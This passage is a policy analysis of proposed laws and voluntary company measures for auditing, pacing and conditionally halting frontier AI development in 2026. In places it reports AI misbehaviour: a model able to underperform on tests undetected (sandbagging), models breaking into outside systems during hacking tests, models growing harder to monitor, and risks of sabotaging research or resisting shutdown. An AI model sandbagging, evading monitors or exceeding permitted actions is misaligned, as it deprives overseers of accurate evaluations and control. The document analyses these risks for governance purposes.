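The federal bill closest to these principles is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to two committees the same day. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Counting these later stages deals with part of the problem that o1 exposed.

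The audit duty falls on "very large" developers, which BillTrack50 describes as those with higher revenue and development spending. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one to continually assess whether the developer's safety measures kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

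The Secretary could then issue an emergency order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that such an order could suspend or restrict development and internal use as well as deployment. The FRONTIER Act therefore covers stages as early as Amodei's November principles do, but only in an emergency. The bill text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A regulator could have good grounds to distrust a model and still be unable to show that the risk is present or impending.

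The bill may have to override the states' own rules to win industry support. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That would probably put the Illinois audits at risk before the first one took place. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but a week later no bill text matched it yet.

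Two other House bills show how much depends on the trigger. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that before releasing a new or substantially modified model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. An applicant for a new drug in the United States gets no such default approval. The default would protect companies from bureaucratic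 delay, but it would also let models through unexamined if the agency were understaffed.

Gottheimer prefers the NSA to private testers because, he says, they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill would replace the voluntary arrangement in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which told agencies to set up a framework in which developers could offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The order stated that this did not authorise mandatory licensing. The government can also interrupt access to a model through export controls, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but these controls govern who may receive a technology and do not impose a safety audit.

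Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require an audit, but it has the heaviest daily fines of these proposals. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down its system, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test, so it appears to fall outside the bill on both counts.

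Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An industry draft followed in October. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy organisation, as saying that this draft was the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm, which is much less than Amodei asked for a month later.

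None of these bills had passed by early December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills. It is unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The table compares the main regimes under which a regulator or a court could hold back a model after some kind of check.

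| Regime and status | Who is covered | Who checks, and who chooses and pays | What the checker may see | Sanction | Can it stop training, or only release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023; never a bill | Developers of advanced general-purpose or high-risk models | A new oversight body; funding left open | Left open | Loss or refusal of a licence | Left open |
| SB 1047, 2024; vetoed | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | An outside auditor that the developer hires | Unredacted material, as needed | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; injunction | Release and most internal use; some safety duties before training |
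| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025; not passed | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Code, data and weights | At least $1 million a day for skipping the programme | Release only |
| EU AI Act; enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal or recall | Sale in the EU; internal use unclear |
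| FRONTIER Act, 2026; in committee | Very large frontier developers, for the audit duty | A licensed organisation that the developer retains | Unredacted records at any time | Emergency order | Training, internal use and release, if catastrophe is imminent |
| American AI Security Act, 2026; in committee | Models that regulations would define | NSA | The model; information on training, tests and plans | No deployment until the developer follows recommendations | Release only |
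| Amodei, June 2026; proposal | Models above a compute threshold | A government agency or authorised private tester; funding left open | Enough to test four risks | Block or reverse release | Release only |
| Amodei, principles one to three, November 2026; proposal | Frontier companies | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for the embedded evaluators | Block the activity that poses the risk | Training, internal use and release |

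Under SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. A government licence helps, because an auditor that can lose its right to work has more to lose than one client. But Brundage and colleagues would have someone other than the company pay for any audit meant to catch deception. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors impressive access but doesn't meet this standard, because the developer pays them.

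### The voluntary White House accord

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that companies that sign agree to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called for "self-policing", but the accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

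The accord has one clear advantage over the regimes in the table, because it already exists and the leading American companies have signed it. It needed no vote in Congress. It differs from those regimes in enforcement. A company that picks a weak auditor or ignores a bad report breaks a promise, but the accord gives nobody the power to fine it or stop its model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Amodei's November essay went further by asking for mandatory tests and for risk assessments of models that companies use internally. Amodei has still welcomed the accord as a step in the right direction.

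### The objection that audits lack teeth

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the first three of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would change much. The leading companies already test their models and have outsiders test them too. He thinks neither the tests nor an audit of them would have "teeth", and he wants Anthropic to explain what would give them teeth.

He is most sceptical about risk assessments. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that a company such as xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game if it wanted to. As evidence, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. This doesn't show that either document is false, but it suggests that when reporting is required, lawyers tend to write a careful minimum for the regulator while the company makes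 its important decisions under a different document.

Fines are the most obvious means of enforcement, but often a weak one. The Risk Evaluation Act's minimum penalty adds up to $365 million over a year. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and a company with that much money might treat the fine as a cost of doing business. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover grows with the company, so it should deter better.

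Powers to block a model are a stronger reply. Mowshowitz perhaps gives Amodei too little credit, since Amodei's second principle would let authorities stop a release or a training run. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral also addresses a real worry that a damning audit report will be ignored, because the auditor has to send the report to somebody who can act on it.

But a power to block is only as useful as the standard that triggers it, and "unacceptable risk" and "imminent catastrophic risk" are both vague. Apollo's inconclusive tests of Astra would surely not have given a regulator grounds to block Astra under the FRONTIER Act. Under Amodei's second principle, the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof, and Mowshowitz is right if the regulator does.

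Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, go further. They argue, Common Dreams reports, that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. Companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a serious objection to any regime that mainly issues approvals. It has less force against compliance audits like those in Illinois, which offer less assurance but don't depend on predicting what a model will do. An auditor can check, for example, whether a company followed its release procedure or secured its weights.

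Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks Anthropic's lobbying has worked against it. He suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether the company supports it.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's programme that companies have begun to carry out, so there is some evidence of what employee-like access means in practice.

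Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled, and it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

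The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much better. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, and Anthropic may ask only for limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of information it had to remove and whether it thought the removal was justified. This is a good rule because Anthropic would be embarrassed if it asked for an unreasonable redaction.

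METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News describes three tiers of evaluators. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely.

In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and no outsider could have produced the estimate without that access. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic kept much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot check, which is still much better than trusting Anthropic's.

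OpenAI has moved more slowly. Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz read this as a retreat from the pledge to the weaker accord, though he hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

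He later wrote that both companies were letting evaluators in and doing useful work with them, but that neither had given the full access it promised, because even a company with nothing to hide about safety has intellectual property to protect. On the published terms, Anthropic has come closer to full access than OpenAI. No law requires the arrangement, so either company could narrow the terms or end them. An evaluator who found something alarming could publish it but could not stop a training run.

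## Rules that slow capability improvement

A pacing rule slows the improvement of the best models, released or not, even when evaluators find nothing alarming. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, similarly defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, reach a given level of capability.

These rules have to cover unreleased models, or a developer could comply by keeping its best model to itself. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. A regulator who tracked only public models would have missed the improvement, even though Model 2 was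 probably already helping to build its successor.

A pacing rule also has to bind every leading developer. If one company slows down and an equally advanced rival doesn't, the best model improves at the rival's pace. Most of the proposals below therefore assume a national law. Some restrict training itself, while others restrict the chips available for research or the help researchers may get from AI.

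### Pauses

The bluntest rule is to stop training. The 2023 letter asked developers to stop training only models more powerful than GPT-4, which left smaller experiments unrestricted. Final training runs use only about 10% of the compute that goes into AI research and development, according to felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. During a pause on large runs, researchers could use the other 90% to look for better methods, and chipmakers could keep improving their chips. When the pause ended, developers could train a much stronger model for the same money and would quickly make up part of the delay. This stored-up progress is called an overhang.

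The essay also argues that short pauses tend to come at the wrong time. Extra time is most useful in a "critical window", when models are capable enough for researchers to study a danger but not yet capable enough to cause it. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only delays it, and faster progress after the pause may make the window slightly shorter. Since nobody knows exactly when the window will open, felipecalerof prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen, such as a slowly rising cap on training compute.

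This is a good argument against a short pause with a fixed end date. It is weaker against a long pause, because a slowdown that lasted through the window would lengthen the window. It also undervalues some work that companies can do at any time, such as fixing their own security holes, which doesn't require a more dangerous model.

The AI Futures Project would address part of the overhang by extending the pause to experiments. Companies would have to use all their compute for inference (running finished models) for outside customers, and leave any spare chips idle. Auditors would check that no chip was used for anything else and that the customers were real. But a company that expected the pause could generate training data in advance, and its engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models. The group treats a pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce something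 less burdensome.

Amodei opposes pauses partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to the United States or Anthropic pausing alone. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause by all the relevant parties would be desirable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown or pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries. The quoted statement leaves open whether Anthropic would want such a pause.

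### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would stop development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause is therefore a pacing rule that a release rule would eventually replace. The length of the pause would depend on how fast the department could hire experts and agree on rules, which might take years.

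Sanders and Casar propose a ban on superintelligence that would not expire. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and developing or deploying a system that meets either would be illegal. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

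A ban of this kind allows progress up to a certain level of capability and stops it there, so its effect depends almost entirely on where that level is set. The first definition is very broad. A prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already match people across a broad range of tasks, and a company could just as reasonably argue that the range isn't broad enough. The phrase about easy modification is presumably meant to catch a company that stops one training step short of the limit, but it would require officials to judge what a model could do after changes that nobody has made.

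The new department would have to monitor models at every stage of development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer could evade the ban if its model underperformed on the department's tests. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when told to. A developer could also move the work abroad. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls partly to prevent superintelligence from appearing elsewhere.

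Casar said the bill would also immediately halt the capacity for AI to develop new AI in place of humans, according to a press release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That would restrict recursive self-improvement much more tightly than a waiting period, which always ends. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and if the next Congress passed it, Trump, who has resisted much milder rules, could still veto it.

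### Fixed shares of compute

A less drastic rule lets research continue on fewer chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that each frontier company should spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. The company keeps earning money, and no chips have to stand idle. The group also argues that a government would find this rule harder to use against a company it dislikes than a risk ceiling, because the same percentages apply to everyone, while a risk ceiling depends on an assessor's judgement.

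How much would a 5% share slow research? The economist Li Gan offers a simple way to estimate it. In the model that Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% with customers. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so doubling the chips raises the speed by only about 41%. Under those two assumptions, a cut in the research share from 50% to 5% leaves

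√(5 ÷ 50) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32

or about 32% of the original speed. Research that would have taken one year would take a little over three.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the same cut would leave 10% of the speed. With stronger diminishing returns (an exponent of 0.3 instead of the square root's 0.5), it would leave about 50%. The starting share matters too. Gan reports that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If 5 percentage points of that went to safety and the other 68 to capability research, cutting capability research to 5% of compute would leave about 27% of the speed. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would. That would make the effective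 research share 10% and leave about 45% of the speed.

A fixed share also allows more chips for research as companies buy more of them. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a 5% share would contain as many chips after about 20 months as the original 50% share did. Research would then be back to its old speed, or faster if models had become better research assistants, but still slower than without the rule.

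Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capability regularly and adjust the shares. It suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results on many benchmarks, with some private tests to make cheating harder. A company might train its models to do badly on tests of AI research so that progress looked slower. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on research tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it had trained models to do badly.

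felipecalerof would limit the amount of research compute as well as tax it. There would be a hard cap on each company's total, a progressive tax on use below the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. A cap has the advantage that a company can't grow its way out of it by buying more chips for customers. The tax would let the most valuable research continue, but it would slow research less and less as companies became willing to pay more.

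Shares and caps both require someone to know what each chip is doing. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting practice tasks, which is also inference. A developer could sell computing time to a friendly customer, have the customer run the practice tasks, and buy back the graded results. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It would rely on auditors with employee-level access, and it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. These measures would probably catch a large diversion of chips. A small one could go undetected for longer, and if only 5% of chips were allowed for capability research, secretly diverting another 5% would double the number used for it.

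Slower progress does not always reduce danger. Gan separates the risk of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the risk of each step to a more powerful one. A slowdown keeps a model of each strength in use for longer, so it increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. The benefit comes from giving safety research more time to produce results before the next step. This is a good reason to pair any limit on capability research with a minimum for safety research, as the 70/25 proposal does.

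### Telling safety research from capability research

Any rule that exempts safety research has to separate it from capability research, and the two overlap. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, partly because a company knows far more about its projects than an inspector does.

Its remedy is to require publication. A company could count any work towards the 25%, provided it published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. If it used those chips for capability research, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Inspectors would mainly check that the work was public, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuse.

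A company that has to publish everything may keep its latest code and methods out of its safety experiments. The experiments would then use outdated systems, making the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capability was published. The minimum share would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and rise towards 25% if the scheme worked.

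This is a clever answer to the problem of incentives, but it only partly solves the problem of pace, because an accidental advance in capability still improves the best models after publication. It may improve them faster, since every company can use it. Such advances seem to matter in Gan's simulations, where committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does little harm unless that research also advances capability. The risks in the model are assumed, so these results are only a guide. The rule would also need an exception for safety research that is unsuitable for publication, such as a study of how to defeat a model's safeguards.

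The AI Futures Project seriously considers an alternative in which auditors confirm that work is really safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability findings into its models. The government would then account for that gain when setting the minimum. This would keep secrets inside the company, but it would again require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, and the auditors would often have to rely on the company's own explanation of a project's purpose.

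### Keeping new models out of AI research

Other rules limit which AI models researchers may use. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's fourth principle has a shorter delay. Diario TI says a company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, though it could use the model for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the delay. Mynavi News adds that the delay would give human researchers time to study the new model.

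Both are waiting periods, but the nine-month one is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's. It also applies to every new model, while Amodei's applies only after a large jump in capability.

A second example, using assumed numbers, shows the effect of a wait of this length. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as they could with the old one, so that producing the next generation takes 120 days with the new model and 180 days (120 × 1.5) with the old one. During a 90-day wait, the researchers use the old model and complete 90 of those 180 days of work. They finish the rest with the new model in 60 days (90 ÷ 1.5), for a total of 150 days. With a 14-day wait, 166 days of work remain, which take about 111 days with the new model, for a total of about 125 days.

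Each day of waiting therefore costs only a third of a day, because researchers still have the old model. If the new model speeds up research by a factor of *s*, a wait of *w* days adds *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, as long as the researchers don't finish the generation during the wait. The delay grows when the new model is a bigger help:

| Waiting period | Length of a generation if the new model speeds research 1.5 times | Length of a generation if it speeds research 3 times |
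|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days |
| 14 days | about 125 days | about 129 days |
| 60 days | 140 days | 160 days |
| 90 days | 150 days | 180 days |

In the 1.5-times case, a nine-month wait would last longer than the generation itself, so the new model would never help build its immediate successor, and the generation would take at least 180 days.

No measurement gives the right speed-up for this calculation. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but that finding, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Those periods are several model generations apart, and some sceptics attribute much of the change to Anthropic's spending on chips.

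In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. In the example, a 90-day wait gains 30 days per generation, so gaining a year would take twelve generations, or nearly five years. With a 14-day wait, it would take about 27 years.

The wait slows progress more if AI research suddenly accelerates. Suppose the new model could do the 180 days of work in ten. A 90-day wait would stretch that generation from 10 days to 95, which is the kind of slowdown Amodei wants. But by then the fast model would be more than 90 days old and available for use, so the next generation could take about ten days. Real gaps would be longer, because training takes time however fast the research is. A fixed wait delays each jump in speed but doesn't limit the speed afterward,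 so only an extension by the agency would keep progress slow. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, seems to have been right when he said, as Common Dreams reports, that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating".

The nine-month version would also delay the point at which a model can sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its aims. According to the AI Futures Project, it would probably let the public use a model before the developer could use it for AI research, which would reverse the present order and give society more time to respond. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research should expect companies to lose little by waiting. In the group's modelling, progress under this rule is faster than under fixed shares at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones, where the group thinks time is more valuable.

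To enforce either version, auditors would have to read logs of what each model did and decide whether the model was helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be feasible after some trial and error. It suggests confining all safety research to the chips covered by the publication rule if exceptions for such research prove too easy to abuse.

A determined company could get around the wait in several ways. If the wait starts when training ends, the company could use a nearly finished version of the model before then. Under Amodei's version, it could make a series of small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable". It could also distil the new model into an old one that researchers are free to use. A good law would need to cover unfinished versions, cumulative gains and distilled copies, each of which would give the auditors more to track.

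Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, objects to the whole approach. The author supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. But people have long used AI to improve AI, and the author worries that fear of runaway self-improvement will lead to rules against ordinary and valuable uses. Amodei draws the same distinction between AI assistance and full recursive self-improvement, yet his waiting period restricts both. The best defence of the waiting period is that auditors could check a model's age far more easily than they could judge whether the people in charge still understood what it was doing.

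### The slowdowns of 2026

The companies have tried some of these ideas voluntarily. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that the forthcoming Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says it stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The pause didn't cover all of its training, and Astra began to reach customers in early September.

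By the end of August, Anthropic had also paused some training, shortly after insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking ability, after its models had broken into outside systems during such tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, researchers who normally work on pretraining worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their usual jobs. Axios judged that both companies had slowed some work but that "neither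 is stopping".

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry attributed these pauses directly to the Pacing the Frontier letter. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called them a possible success for pacing but hoped that companies would act before an incident next time. But both pauses were closer to conditional development, because each company stopped in response to a safety problem and restarted when it was satisfied with the repairs.

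Anthropic's decision to delay its planned November pretraining run by at least six weeks is closer to what Roon asked for. The Straits Times quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company also moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference into security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 more. It held back the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It still released other products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

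WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real concession in such a close race, but a single delay postpones one model without changing the rate of improvement after it. The small experiments that continued during the six weeks may also produce a better recipe for the January run, which would let Anthropic recover some of the time, as expected under the overhang argument.

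Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know whether the delay happened. Nobody outside had seen the original November date, and the company decides when its security is good enough to start. This is a fair complaint about the public evidence, but the commentary partly answers it by reporting that Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was very probably real.

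The 14-day waiting period is a trial of Amodei's fourth principle. It starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and it applies only to capability research. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls his company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require. Under the assumptions in the example above, the waiting period would lengthen a 120-day generation by about 4%.

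The trial could still help in working out how to enforce a longer wait. For now, Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research, and Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions that a coding agent can ignore. An evaluator with the access METR has might be able to compare the company's labels with what staff asked the new model to do during those 14 days. Legislators now lack evidence of how often the two kinds of research can be told apart in practice, and publishing that comparison would give them some.

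## Rules that let development continue only if safety conditions are met

Conditional development rules and release rules both rely on tests, but under a conditional development rule, a failed test stops training or internal use. How much the rule slows a developer depends on how well the safety work goes, which nobody knows in advance.

Suppose a developer may not start training its next model until its monitoring software catches 95% of the harmful actions that testers have hidden in the current model's work (the figures are invented). On 1 January the software catches 80%, and the engineers expect to have everything else ready by 1 July. If safety researchers raise the rate by four percentage points a month, they reach 95% in late April and the run starts on time, so the rule causes no delay. At two points a month they get there in mid-August, and the run starts six weeks late. If the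 rate gets stuck at 90%, the run never starts. When the safety work meets the standard at time *S* and the run is otherwise ready at time *R*, the delay is

max(0, *S* − *R*)

which has no upper limit.

A developer can shorten this delay by putting more people on safety, which a fixed waiting period doesn't reward. It can also lower the standard to 90%, if it has the power to do so. The stuck case is also realistic, because the catch rate could fall with each new model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

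### Responsible scaling policies

The earliest rules of this kind were promises companies made about their own conduct. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company would test whether its models could, for example, copy themselves in the wild or help a novice make a biological weapon, and use the results to assign each model an AI Safety Level (ASL). Its models at the time were at ASL-2. Anthropic promised to hold back any model that was too risky for its safeguards, and to pause training if the safeguards fell behind.

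Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if necessary. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar.

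Many of these commitments apply only to release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical capability level for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Only the Critical requirement clearly makes development depend on safety conditions. The lack of such a requirement at the High level matters most for self-improvement, because a company can use a model to improve its AI without releasing it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the High level in that area.

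### Karnofsky's comparison with a pause

In 2023, Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared these policies with a pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause. He put the risk of misaligned AI running the world at between 10% and 90% if developers soon built sufficiently advanced AI on roughly the path they were following.

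His ideal pause would be global and would stop large training runs, as well as work on better algorithms and on the chips most useful for training. It would end only on a very demanding condition, that researchers could show how to advance a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe. The pause would resume before anyone went beyond that point, and this cycle could go on for decades.

He doubted that a campaign for a pause would produce one like that. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban on only large training runs might build up a large overhang. Weak enforcement might drive cautious people out of the field and leave it to careless ones. He thought a US law against training anything larger than the best existing models, in force until scientists could limit the risks, would probably be good even without an international agreement. A pause by executive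 order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both views with little confidence.

He liked responsible scaling policies because people could support them without agreeing about the danger. People who think the risks are remote expect the condition never to apply, while those who think safety research will keep up expect developers to meet it. Even someone mainly worried about China can accept a rule that imposes no burden until a specific danger appears. Companies could also learn from the policies before legislators tried to write something similar. But he warned that governments might treat voluntary policies as sufficient. He thought binding regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter.

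This was a reasonable argument in 2023, and agreement on the principle did spread. But the promises weakened as they became harder to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, treats this as permission for a company to relax its safeguards whenever a rival does. That is a little harsh, since The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports a condition that overall risk must not rise, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had.

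A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because its evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons. In its 2023 policy, the company had promised to define, before training an ASL-3 model, both the capabilities that would count as ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. Obsolete found that the policy in force in May 2025 included the capability thresholds but not the detailed warning tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. This was a fairly small retreat, and Anthropic did apply the stricter protections, but the company had rewritten one of its own conditions before it could delay anything.

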